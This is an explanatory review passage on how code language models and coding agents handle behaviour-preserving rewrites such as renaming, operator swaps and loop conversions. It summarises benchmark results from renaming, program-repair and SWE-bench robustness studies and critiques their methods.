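Another part of the exit-code study does keep each program's behaviour fixed. Marinov and colleagues changed the language's rules and the programs together, in two conditions like those of *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. In one, `*` meant division and `/` meant multiplication, and other operators swapped meanings in the same way. In the other, new symbols replaced the operators and keywords. A program that divided by zero in the original language still did so in both conditions, but in the first the division was written as `3045 * 0`, which causes no error in any ordinary language.

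On human-written programs, two of the three best models did worse when familiar symbols exchanged meanings than when new symbols replaced them. Under one way of writing the rules, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% with the normal symbols, 98% with new ones and 77% with exchanged meanings. Ministral 3 14B with step-by-step reasoning scored 99%, 91% and 79%. Both models did fairly well with unfamiliar symbols, so their larger losses with familiar ones are good evidence that learned meanings interfered.

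Most of the other models did worse with the new symbols than with exchanged meanings. Across all the models and both ways of writing the rules, the median drop was 32 points with new symbols and 19 with exchanged meanings. But the new symbols also replaced keywords such as `break` and `continue`, which kept their normal form when the operators exchanged meanings. Two of the five kinds of error in the test involve those keywords, and models had particular trouble with them under the new symbols. Changing only the operators in both conditions would make the comparison fairer.

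## Renaming: missing and misleading names

Renaming is the most common equivalent rewrite in research, but its results are among the hardest to interpret. Programmers choose names to tell readers what code is for, and those names are usually accurate, so a model that does worse without them may simply have lost useful information.

Comparing two kinds of new name helps with this problem. In the earlier function `capped_sum`, replacing `limit` with `var2` removes a cue, while replacing it with `today` adds a misleading one, because `today` suggests a different purpose. Neither change affects how the program behaves. If a model answers correctly when names are missing but wrongly when they are misleading, lost information cannot explain the error, because the code must have held enough information for the answer without the original names.

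### What missing names take away

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four models to summarise code before and after removing its descriptive names. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Python class as a Minesweeper game. After the renaming, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned the game.

The score for GPT-4o's summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, and the other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. For solutions to programming contests, no model lost more than 6 points. Variable names in the contest code had a median length of about two characters, compared with about eight in the classes, so there was less information to remove. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores are less reliable than the difference between the two kinds of code.

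A good summary can legitimately depend on names, so these losses are not good evidence of a shortcut. Output prediction should not depend on names, yet in a preliminary test Le and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest solutions. They suspect that familiar names help models recall memorised outputs. Descriptive names may also make a long calculation easier to follow, so losing them would lower accuracy even without memorisation.

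### Four sets of names for one program

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared missing and misleading names with a method called Face/Off. They gave each program four sets of names:

- the original names
- similar names, which CodeBERT represents as close in meaning to the originals
- anonymous names, such as `func0` and `var0`
- confusing names, taken from an unrelated program that they call the donor

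With names from an imaginary donor that counts overdue dates, `capped_sum` might look like this:

```python
def count_overdue(dates, today):
    late = 0
    for d in range(len(dates)):
        if dates[d] < today:
            late = late + dates[d]
        else:
            late = late + today
    return late
```

The function still returns 14 for the list `[3, 8, 5]` and the number 6, although a hurried reader might think it counts dates.

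Shen and colleagues changed only names that the program itself defines, so `range` and `len` stay as they are, and checked that the syntax tree was otherwise identical. They picked donors at random without checking how much each differed from the original program. Some confusing names may therefore fit quite well by accident, which would make the measured effect smaller.

### Results by task

Three of the four tasks used 600 open-source functions and their descriptions. In matching, the model decided whether a description fitted a function. In search, it ranked functions by how well they fitted a description, and in summarisation it wrote a one-sentence description of a function. For the fourth task, completion, Shen and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They gave the model the first part of a solution and tested whether the finished program worked.

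The search score is 100 divided by the rank of the correct function, averaged over all searches. It is 100 if the correct function always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. The other scores in the table are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Matching | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
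| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Search | Text-embedding-3 | 91.5 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 47.2 |
| Completion | GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Completion | Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
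| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Scores on the matching task understate the losses from renaming, because half the descriptions were wrong and a model that rejected everything would still score 50%. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions with original names, 59% with anonymous names and only 39% with confusing ones. It rejected nearly all the wrong descriptions in all three cases. Llama 3 also began to accept wrong descriptions, from none with original names to 18% with confusing ones.

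The paper reports GPT-3.5-turbo's matching scores inconsistently. The table gives 71.5% as the score with similar names, but elsewhere the paper gives 71.5% as the score with anonymous names. The two values may have been swapped, but the score with confusing names is the lowest either way.

For summarisation, Shen and colleagues scored each summary by how much wording it shared with the original description. All eight models did worse after every kind of renaming, and worst with confusing names. But this measure is crude, because a summary can evidently get much of the score by mentioning the right topic. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 18.75 on the original functions, 14.97 with anonymous names, and 15.04 when the researchers put all the tokens of a function in random order, which destroys the program.

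A function's name seems to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, the average summarisation score was 16.8 for function names, 18.5 for parameters and 19.0 for local variables. The function's name occurred about once per program and a parameter about three times, so the number of changed tokens does not explain the difference.

Names from outside the program also help the models. Hiding them required adding lines that gave each outside function a local placeholder name, so the researchers compared the results with those for programs that had useless lines added instead. Hiding the names lowered matching scores by another two to four points. In programs that kept their original names, the useless lines alone lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by about 14 points and the other three models' scores by less than one.

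### When anonymous names help

In code completion, all four models did better with anonymous names than with similar ones, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with anonymous names than with the originals. That gain may be due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with a total of about 127 problems, which would make the gain about four problems.

The advantage of placeholders over similar names is more consistent. Shen and colleagues suggest that a similar name can bring in unwanted associations, while a placeholder is neutral. A near-synonym that doesn't quite fit the code may mildly mislead the model.

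Confusing names hurt performance most here too. In one example, the original function calculates the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of its numbers from their mean. Given the name `even_odd_count` and the first line, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote code that counts the even and odd numbers and returns the difference. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, this code returns 0, but the example call in the published prompt shows 1.0.

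The model ignored evidence in that case, but completion is generally a weak test for shortcuts. The researchers had removed the written description of each problem, so the function's name was one of the few clues about what to write. A programmer given a half-finished function called `even_odd_count` might reasonably follow the name and assume the first line was a mistake.

### Choosing between two descriptions

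The clearest evidence comes from another version of the matching task. The model received a function and two descriptions, one of that function and one of the donor program, and chose between them.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Confusing names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
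| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

GPT-4o-mini did just as well with anonymous names as with the originals, so it did not need the program's own names to choose correctly. It lost almost 23 points when the names came from the donor. The rest of the code and the two descriptions did not change, so the misleading names must have caused the loss.

A general fall in accuracy can have many causes, including lost information and unfamiliar text, and most of them would not make any particular wrong answer more likely. If a model relies on names, its wrong answers should tend to match the program that the names came from. Because this prediction could have failed, errors that fit it are better evidence of a shortcut than a general fall in accuracy.

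The two-description test cannot by itself show this lean toward the donor's description, because that description is the only wrong answer available. A model that guessed at random would also choose it half the time. Adding a third, unrelated description would distinguish guessing from following the names.

When the code had confusing names, the summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random unrelated one, but they still resembled the correct description most. The names had therefore shifted the summaries towards the donor without replacing the original subject.

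In the two-description test, a model that relied only on the names in the program would nearly always choose the donor, and its accuracy would be far below 50%. The three stronger models still chose correctly about three times in four, so they used other information in the code most of the time, even when it conflicted with the names.

### When nearby code settles the answer

Shen and colleagues added a control in which names should not matter. They chose 317 variables from 217 open-source projects, each with a type that can be worked out from nearby code. For example, a variable that starts at `0` and only ever has 1 added to it holds a whole number, whatever its name. Three models had to pick each variable's type from 15 options. The researchers then replaced each variable's name with a placeholder or with a name that usually belongs to a different type.

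Changing the name moved accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the differences from the original was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini was significantly more accurate with the misleading name than with the placeholder, by 5.4 points, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on names.

This suggests that names have less influence when the code gives a clear local answer. However, the control changed only one name in each program, while the main tests changed every name the program defined. The questions were also easy, and many concerned simple types, such as numbers and text, on which the models already made few errors. A harder control that changed every name would be a better comparison.

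### Attempts to remove the effect

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the summarisation prompt. One added worked examples with altered names and correct answers. The other warned the model that names might be wrong and told it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several scores with confusing names improved, but none matched those with the original names.

Software could do the replacement exactly, before the model sees the code. In the two-description test, this would turn the confusing condition into the anonymous one and remove almost all of the loss for the three stronger models. But it would also remove accurate names, and removing those lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by 8.5 points in the ordinary matching task. Whether replacement is worthwhile depends on how often the names are wrong.

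The researchers also trained three smaller models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, to summarise code with anonymous names. Compared with training on the original code, this raised their scores on code with confusing names by 3.3 to 4.0 points and lowered their scores on code with original names by 1.0 to 1.8 points. A gap of 4.7 to 5.9 points between the two still remained.

Training on an equal mix of original and anonymous code preserved most of the original performance. It raised scores on code with anonymous names by 2.2 to 4.2 points, but scores on code with confusing names rose by less than one point. This makes sense because names in the mixed data were either absent or mostly accurate, so the models could learn to work without names but had few examples from which to learn that a descriptive name might be false. The researchers did not train on confusing names because randomly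 chosen donors give a model no stable pattern to learn.

### Tests on newer models

Face/Off tested models from 2024 or earlier, none trained to reason at length. The earlier renaming studies tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, but neither study gave a program names that together suggest a different purpose. Spiess and colleagues used common but unrelated names, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska mostly used random ones.

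*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) makes a closer comparison using output prediction. It reuses 20 short functions from an earlier experiment with 50 computer science students to compare models with people. The table covers the two best models, both small and both writing out their reasoning.

| | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
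| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| Students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |

Both models did about as well with meaningless names as with the originals, but lost at least 10 points with misleading ones. The two-description test showed the same pattern, though here the code alone determines the answer. The students' average barely changed. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, at 55.6%, but their percentages are consistent with only 27 answers in that condition.

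The number of programs is also small. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss came from the ten JavaScript functions, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. On the ten Python functions it fell from 70% to 65%. In a separate set of 50 questions, misleading names did not consistently make models more confident in their wrong answers than meaningless names did. Confidence rose on 24 questions and fell on 26.

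*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) also reports that models frequently follow names and comments that conflict with the code, both when predicting outputs and when writing tests. A test that follows a misleading name or comment may pass without checking the disputed behaviour, leaving the programmer unaware of the conflict. *NameTrap* (2026) describes using variable names to steer coding agents towards security vulnerabilities.

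A stronger model can correct misleading names in one setting and repeat them in another. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on simulation code with misleading names, such as `attraction` for a repulsive force. In readable code, the model corrected these names in every test. When asked to restore deliberately scrambled code, it kept the wrong names, although its comments usually described the operation correctly.

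In the scrambled case, the model seems to have correctly identified what the code did. Keeping the names may be a sensible response to a request to restore the original, since they were the names in the source. The study covers only two programs, and its author designed and scored the tests alone, but it shows why a wrong name in the output does not prove that a model failed to identify what the code did.

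### Swapping the names of built-in functions

An older test gives familiar names new meanings. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. With a different pair of functions from the paper's main example, the test looks like this:

```python
min, max = max, min

def highest(scores):
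    "Return the highest score"
    return min(scores)
```

The first line swaps the two names, so `min` now finds the largest value and the function is correct. The more familiar `return max(scores)` would return the lowest score.

The swap is not a plain equivalent rewrite, because it changes what Python's built-in `min` does in all the code that follows. The program behaves the same only if the added line comes with a matching change to every later use. A name like `limit` has no meaning in Python until a program defines it, so a programmer can rename it consistently and change nothing else. The test therefore measures whether a model applies a new definition that conflicts with the usual one.

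Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public Python projects. They added a swap to each and compared the probabilities a model gave to the original body, which was now wrong, and to the corrected one. Every model scored this way gave the wrong body the higher probability every time. In some families, including GPT-3, the wrong body's advantage grew with model size, a pattern called inverse scaling. The OpenAI and Salesforce models trained specifically on code did not show clear inverse scaling.

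The researchers could not obtain probabilities from chat models, so they showed each model both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models did so 10% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so the models were systematically choosing the familiar but incorrect program. They had to answer with only a number, so they could not write out any reasoning.

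In a separate conversation, GPT-4 completed the function wrongly, then correctly explained what the swap did. It produced the right line only after the user had questioned its work twice. The model could evidently explain the new definition without applying it.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test on newer models. The closest later evidence comes from *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, in which explicit rules swap the meanings of operators such as `+` and `-`. On short programs that people had adapted from existing solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the variables' final values correctly 97% to 98% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 79%, compared with 99% or more under the normal rules. Models without special training in reasoning scored between 2% and 8%.

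Asking those weaker models to reason step by step raised their accuracy to 65% to 78% under the normal rules, but it stayed at 8% or less when the symbols' meanings were exchanged. With unfamiliar symbols in place of the usual ones, they reached 27% to 56%. They could sometimes follow new rules, but the familiar symbols made this much harder.

The best 2025 models had thus largely overcome the problem on short programs. But on long, randomly generated programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% under the normal rules, 47% to 49% with unfamiliar symbols, and 26% to 39% with swapped meanings.

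## Repairing and completing rewritten code

In repair and completion tasks, a model has to write working code, and researchers check it by running tests. The models in this section answered a prompt without tools, unlike coding agents, which can search a repository and run programs.

Failures in these tasks are harder to trace to a cause than wrong predictions of a program's output. To repair a rewritten function, a model must find the mistake, infer what the function should do, and write a fix that fits the new names and structure. A rewrite could interfere with any of these steps.

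### Worst-case scores in ReCode

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) built *ReCode*, an early benchmark for code completion, from two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They made more than 30 kinds of change to the problem descriptions, function names, code syntax and layout. For the syntax and layout changes, the prompt also contained the first half of a correct solution, and the model wrote the rest. The syntax changes were operand swaps, conversions between `for` and `while` loops, dead code, and three ways of renaming the most frequent variable.

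The researchers made five versions of each problem for each kind of change. A model got credit for a problem only if its code passed the tests for every version of every kind of change in the group, up to 30 versions for syntax. The score of the strongest model, a 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model trained on Python, fell from 54.9% to 15.9% on HumanEval and from 57.1% to 3.8% on MBPP.

This scoring rule makes large drops likely. If a model solves each version of a problem independently with probability 0.9, it solves all five versions 59% of the time and all 30 only 4% of the time. Results on real versions are not independent, but Wang and colleagues found that the drop grew as they added versions. The worst case is relevant to someone who needs the model to work however the code looks, but it is a poor guide to how often a single rewrite causes an error.

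Syntax changes reduced performance the most, with an average worst-case loss of 73% on HumanEval, compared with 43% for layout changes. However, several layout changes produce the same text every time, so models were tested on fewer distinct versions in that group.

One faulty version is also enough to fail a problem. When people compared a sample of changed prompts with the originals, a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of pairs. In one published example, the word "string" in a problem description became "chain".

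### Which rewrites developers find natural

Many equivalent rewrites produce code that no programmer would write, and researchers disagree about whether tests should include such code. In earlier program repair experiments, models failed on rewritten versions of 20% to 35% of the bugs they had previously repaired. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) objects that some of those rewrites are too unrealistic to matter, such as renaming `val1` to `b5saeqw1`.

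The researchers first interviewed four senior developers about what makes a rewrite unnatural. Based on the answers, they defined a rewrite as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks the code's conventions. Ten other developers applied these criteria to 1,098 rewrites of 220 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. Five developers rated each rewrite, and the researchers accepted a verdict if at least four agreed.

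By this standard, 641 rewrites (58%) were natural and 214 (19%) were unnatural. The developers were divided on the other 243. The share of unnatural rewrites depended strongly on the type of change:

| Type of change | Rewrites | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 854 | 16% |
| Expressions, including operand swaps | 140 | 7% |
| Statements, including block swaps and loop conversions | 104 | 65% |

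Swapping operands usually raises surprisal, but developers rarely objected to the group of rewrites that includes these swaps. A rewrite can evidently be improbable and still look acceptable to a reader.

Le-Cong and colleagues also tested whether surprisal could replace the developers' ratings. The average surprisal of the rewritten code was no use, because it depended almost entirely on the original's surprisal. The relative change from original to rewrite worked better. Under the model Code Llama, an unnatural rewrite had a larger relative increase than a natural one in 70% of random pairings, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratings are also uncertain, since agreement between the developers was only fair.

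### How many failures are false alarms

Le-Cong and colleagues gave seven repair systems the original and rewritten bugs, along with the exact location of each fault. They recorded every case in which a rewrite made the proposed fix better or worse. Unnatural rewrites caused 24.6% of these changes, natural ones 52.4%, and disputed ones the rest. They call the changes caused by unnatural rewrites false alarms, meaning that the failures are real but unlikely to matter in practice.

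Unnatural rewrites made up 19.5% of the total but caused a somewhat larger share of the changed results. By these figures, an unnatural rewrite was about 1.4 times as likely as a natural one to change the result. Part of that difference may come from the type of rewrite, since statement-level rewrites, which rearrange more code, made up about a third of the unnatural group but only 4% of the natural one.

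The next table shows how each system's number of correct fixes changed from its result on the original bugs. Two of the researchers checked each fix by hand, because a wrong fix can pass the tests.

| Repair system | All rewrites | Natural rewrites only |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaRepair | −17.9% | −11.8% |
| Recoder | −14.0% | −6.5% |
| SequenceR | −31.4% | −29.7% |
| SelfAPR | −25.5% | −22.5% |
| RewardRepair | −35.6% | −28.6% |
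| InCoder | −9.0% | −1.5% |
| RepairLLaMA | −23.2% | −23.1% |

Leaving out the unnatural and disputed rewrites removed most of InCoder's loss but almost none of RepairLLaMA's. Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat smaller losses for natural rewrites, between 1.9% and 22.4%. By either set of figures, most of the systems still did clearly worse on rewrites that developers considered natural.

### Whether to test with unnatural code

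The case for leaving unnatural rewrites out of a test is practical. A company choosing a repair tool needs to know how the tool will handle code its programmers might write. If unnatural rewrites dominate the test, the company may choose the wrong tool, and the tool's developers may spend time fixing weaknesses that users never encounter.

Studies that take this view still have to decide what counts as natural. In *Exploring and Lifting the Robustness of LLM-powered Automated Program Repair*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this by comparing 500 accepted Java solutions to ten problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, and deriving nine rewrites from the differences. Different ways of writing a condition, such as `a > 0` and `0 < a`, appeared in 18% of the solutions, and different kinds of loop in 16%.

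Converting a loop is natural by that standard, but the developers in the other study mostly rejected the group of rewrites that includes it. The two standards measure different things, since a `while` loop may be common in general and still be a worse choice than the `for` loop it replaces.

Xue and colleagues found unstable repairs even when the rewrites were drawn from real coding habits. For Mistral Large, 40.1% of the tests based on Defects4J exposed instability, compared with 4.9% of those based on QuixBugs, a set of short classic algorithms.

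Unnatural rewrites can help show what a model has learned. A test that uses only ordinary-looking code leaves out many of the cases where common coding patterns and the code's actual behaviour point to different answers, so a model that relied on those patterns could still do well. Unnatural code is rare, but that doesn't matter if the aim is to find out how the model reaches its answers.

But such code may be a poor probe, because it may also remove information or add work. Operand swaps largely avoid both problems, and developers seem to find most of these swaps acceptable, so both sides could use them.

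For other rewrites, the choice depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate practical risk, a test should weight each rewrite by how often it occurs in real code. To detect shortcuts, it should select rewrites by their surprisal and report results for natural and unnatural ones separately.

### Natural rewrites and stronger models

In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used only rewrites that developers had rated as natural in earlier work. They prompted seven models ten times for each original bug and ten times for its rewritten version. On Defects4J, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate fell from 77.3% to 72.4%, GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 35.1% to 19.1%.

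The method exaggerates these losses because it includes only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form. Suppose a model fixes a certain kind of bug in 6% of attempts, whatever the code looks like. On the bugs it happens to fix at least once in ten attempts, its success rate will average 13%, but on the rewritten versions of those bugs it will average 6%. StarCoder2, the weakest model, fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, and this selection could explain almost all of that drop.

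The effect is much smaller for strong models, which repeatedly fix most of the included bugs. Some results are too extreme to be chance. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original code and in none after the rewrite.

De Koning and colleagues suspect that the models memorised code from Defects4J, which is old and widely copied. Losses were largest for bugs in the files with the lowest surprisal, in the four models whose probabilities they could obtain. Low surprisal may mean that a model saw the file in training, but it may also mean that the code is very ordinary. On a newer set of bugs from 2023, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o showed no average loss. This is also consistent with memorisation, but the comparison uses only the 37 and 17 bugs that the models could fix.

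### HEJ-Robust

*HEJ-Robust* (July 2026) applies eight rewrites to 164 short Java programs with deliberately inserted bugs, producing 1,450 rewritten cases. It tests two versions of the model PLBART and three of CodeT5. All five models are small and old by 2026 standards, but other researchers had already trained them to repair code. Each model proposed ten fixes per bug, and a bug counted as fixed if any of the ten passed the tests.

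The table gives the smallest and largest relative change in score among the five models.

| Rewrite | Cases | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming a local variable | 100 | −50.5% to −57.3% |
| Renaming a method | 149 | −3.1% to −8.0% |
| Renaming a parameter | 162 | +4.7% to −5.9% |
| Reversing a true-or-false variable and its uses | 7 | too few cases |
| Converting a loop | 142 | −4.8% to −16.8% |
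| Swapping the operands of `==` or `!=` | 603 | −7.1% to −13.7% |
| Inserting a log statement | 173 | +1.6% to −9.7% |
| Inserting a try-catch block | 114 | −10.4% to −42.9% |

The scores appear to contain a calculation error. With seven bugs, a model that fixes one should score 14.3%, but the paper reports several scores of 12.5%, which is 1 / (7 + 1). In the results for local variables, the smaller PLBART model scored 14.53% on 100 bugs, although a score out of 100 should be a whole percentage. That figure matches 17 / (100 + 17). In both cases, it is as if the researchers had added the fixed bugs to the total before dividing.

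All ten scores for local variables fit this formula. If the formula explains them, that model actually fixed 17 bugs before the rewrite and 7 after it, and the five models' losses were between 58% and 63%, slightly larger than reported.

The size of that loss is hard to explain. The paper suggests that the models depend on patterns of names, but new parameter names chosen by the same method had almost no effect. Each rewrite changed only one name. Local variables may matter more for repair, or something may have gone wrong in preparing that set of programs. Repeating the test with a second set of new names would help show which explanation is right.

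The losses from try-catch blocks, which tell a program what to do if an error occurs, may arise partly because some rewrites are not equivalent to the original code. In the paper's example, the block encloses the line that creates a variable, and it ignores any error. In Java, code after the block could no longer use that variable, and a method that should stop with an error might carry on.

The operand swaps are better evidence because they add no work, keep every name and cover the most cases. All five models did worse on them, but the loss was moderate, and the paper does not report how much scores vary when a model tries the same bugs again.

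### Assertions for hardware designs

Aditi (2026), in *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, counted how many individual answers each rewrite changed. SystemVerilog is a language for describing computer chips, and an assertion is a statement about a design that software can check automatically. For every assignment in a design, the model had to write an assertion giving the exact condition under which that assignment happens. For example:

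```systemverilog
if (a)
    x = y;
else if (b)
    x = z;
```

The second assignment happens only if `a` is false and `b` is true, so the correct condition is `!a && b`. A model that writes only `b` has ignored the first branch.

The study covered 40 designs with 295 assignments. One rewrite reversed the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", and another replaced names with labels such as `id_000`. The third added unnecessary parentheses, turning `a && b` into something like `((a) && (b))`. Software compared the model's condition with the correct one for every combination of true and false, so any equivalent form was accepted.

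| Model | Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lost | Gained | Invariance failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Order | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Names | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Order | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Names | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
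| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

Parentheses caused the most invariance failures in both models, although they make the grouping more explicit and leave the logic, names and order of the rest of the code unchanged. Aditi inspected 30 of the lost answers from all three rewrites. In 28, the model gave a wrong condition, often by leaving out an earlier branch. In the other two, it merged several assignments into one assertion.

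The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain the changes. But when two answers are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt might alter which one the model chooses. DeepSeek lost 43 answers and gained 31 with the parentheses added, which could largely reflect this instability. Qwen lost 45 and gained only 12, so the parentheses seem to have systematically harmed its performance. A control with an irrelevant change, such as an extra blank line, would help to distinguish instability from systematic harm.

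The sample is small, and answers about the same design are not independent. The 95% interval for Qwen's invariance failure rate with parentheses runs from 10.5% to 34.1%. Of the six changes in average accuracy, only Qwen's drop with parentheses was clearly different from zero. Aditi draws no conclusion about the cause of the failures.

### How average accuracy hides reversals

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions before and after a rewrite:

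| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers lost | 2 | 20 |
| Correct answers gained | 12 | 30 |
| Correct after | 70 | 70 |
| Invariance failure | 2 / 60 = 3.3% | 20 / 60 = 33.3% |

Both models improve by ten points, but Model B fails on a third of the questions it had answered correctly. The change in accuracy depends only on gains minus losses, whereas invariance failure measures only the losses.

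After renaming, DeepSeek's correct answers rose from 159 to 188, or by 9.8 points, because it gained 60 and lost 31. From the two totals alone, a reader could tell only that it had lost between 0 and 107 correct answers. Aditi suggests that neutral names may remove misleading cues in some designs and useful ones in others.

The repair studies contain similar reversals. Under natural rewrites, RepairLLaMA's fixes became worse for 35 of 204 bugs and better for 27. InCoder repaired one bug correctly only after `ctxt` became the more usual `context`, so making code more ordinary can help. *HEJ-Robust* reports only overall scores, so the small changes it found after renaming parameters could hide many gains and losses.

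Developers could also use reversals to detect unreliable answers. Aditi proposes generating assertions from several equivalent versions of a design and flagging any disagreement, but has not tested this. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes CCTest, a related tool for code completion that collects completions for several versions of a program and selects the completion closest to the average. Neither method would catch a mistake that the model makes on every version.

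## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file, editing a line or running a program, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, determines which tools the model has and how it receives results.

Unusual code might be less of a problem for an agent than for a model repairing code from a single prompt, because only the agent can test its changes. But an agent also has to find the right code among hundreds or thousands of files, and rewriting can make the search harder.

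### How SWE-bench scores a repair

Many agent studies take their tasks from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The agent receives the original problem report and the project's code from before its developers fixed the problem. The changes the agent makes to the code are called its patch.

The agent solves the task only if its code then passes every test in two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing. Suppose a user reports that the earlier function `capped_sum` crashes when a value is missing. A fail-to-pass test might check that `[3, None, 8]` with limit 6 now returns 9, and a pass-to-pass test might check that `[3, 8, 5]` with the same limit still returns 14.

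In 2023 the best model solved 1.96% of SWE-bench tasks. Later studies mostly use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that, according to *UTBoost* (2025), human reviewers had checked for faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added harder tasks in several programming languages, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. They acknowledge that a valid solution can fail tests written for a different solution. This matters less when the same tests score both the original and the rewritten code.

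### The experiment

Mahmud and colleagues tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. They ran each model in two scaffolds, which gave 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives the model a command line and keeps everything in a single growing conversation. OpenCode offers 13 tools and can hand parts of the work to subagents.

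In every configuration, the agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 17,280 runs. To make each version, the software randomly chose three of the fourteen rewrites and a set of files, then changed 70% of the suitable places in each file. It always included the files that the developers' fix had changed, so that the rewrites reached code the agent had to edit, and it never changed the tests. In a typical task, the rewrites targeted about 7% of the lines.

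The researchers chose tasks that Opus 4.5 had solved before, which left room for its success rate to fall. This choice should not have created much of an artificial drop, because they then measured the success rate on the original code in 20 runs. The results may not apply to tasks that are harder for Opus 4.5.

A more serious risk is that a rewrite changes the code's behaviour. A test could then fail whatever the agent did, and the failure would count as a loss of robustness. *Semantic-preserving transformations as mutation operators* (2025) reports that a manual check found 23 of 39 previously published rewrites changed behaviour. Mahmud and colleagues wrote cautious rules and tested each rewrite on three projects, but they did not test every version they gave to the agents. Running the pass-to-pass tests on each version before the agent started would have caught some of the remaining faults.

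### Why each version got one run

Agents often get different results on the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36.

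Mahmud and colleagues therefore compared success rates for each task separately:

loss = success rate on the original − success rate on the rewritten versions

They then averaged the losses over the tasks. Both sides of the comparison contain the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

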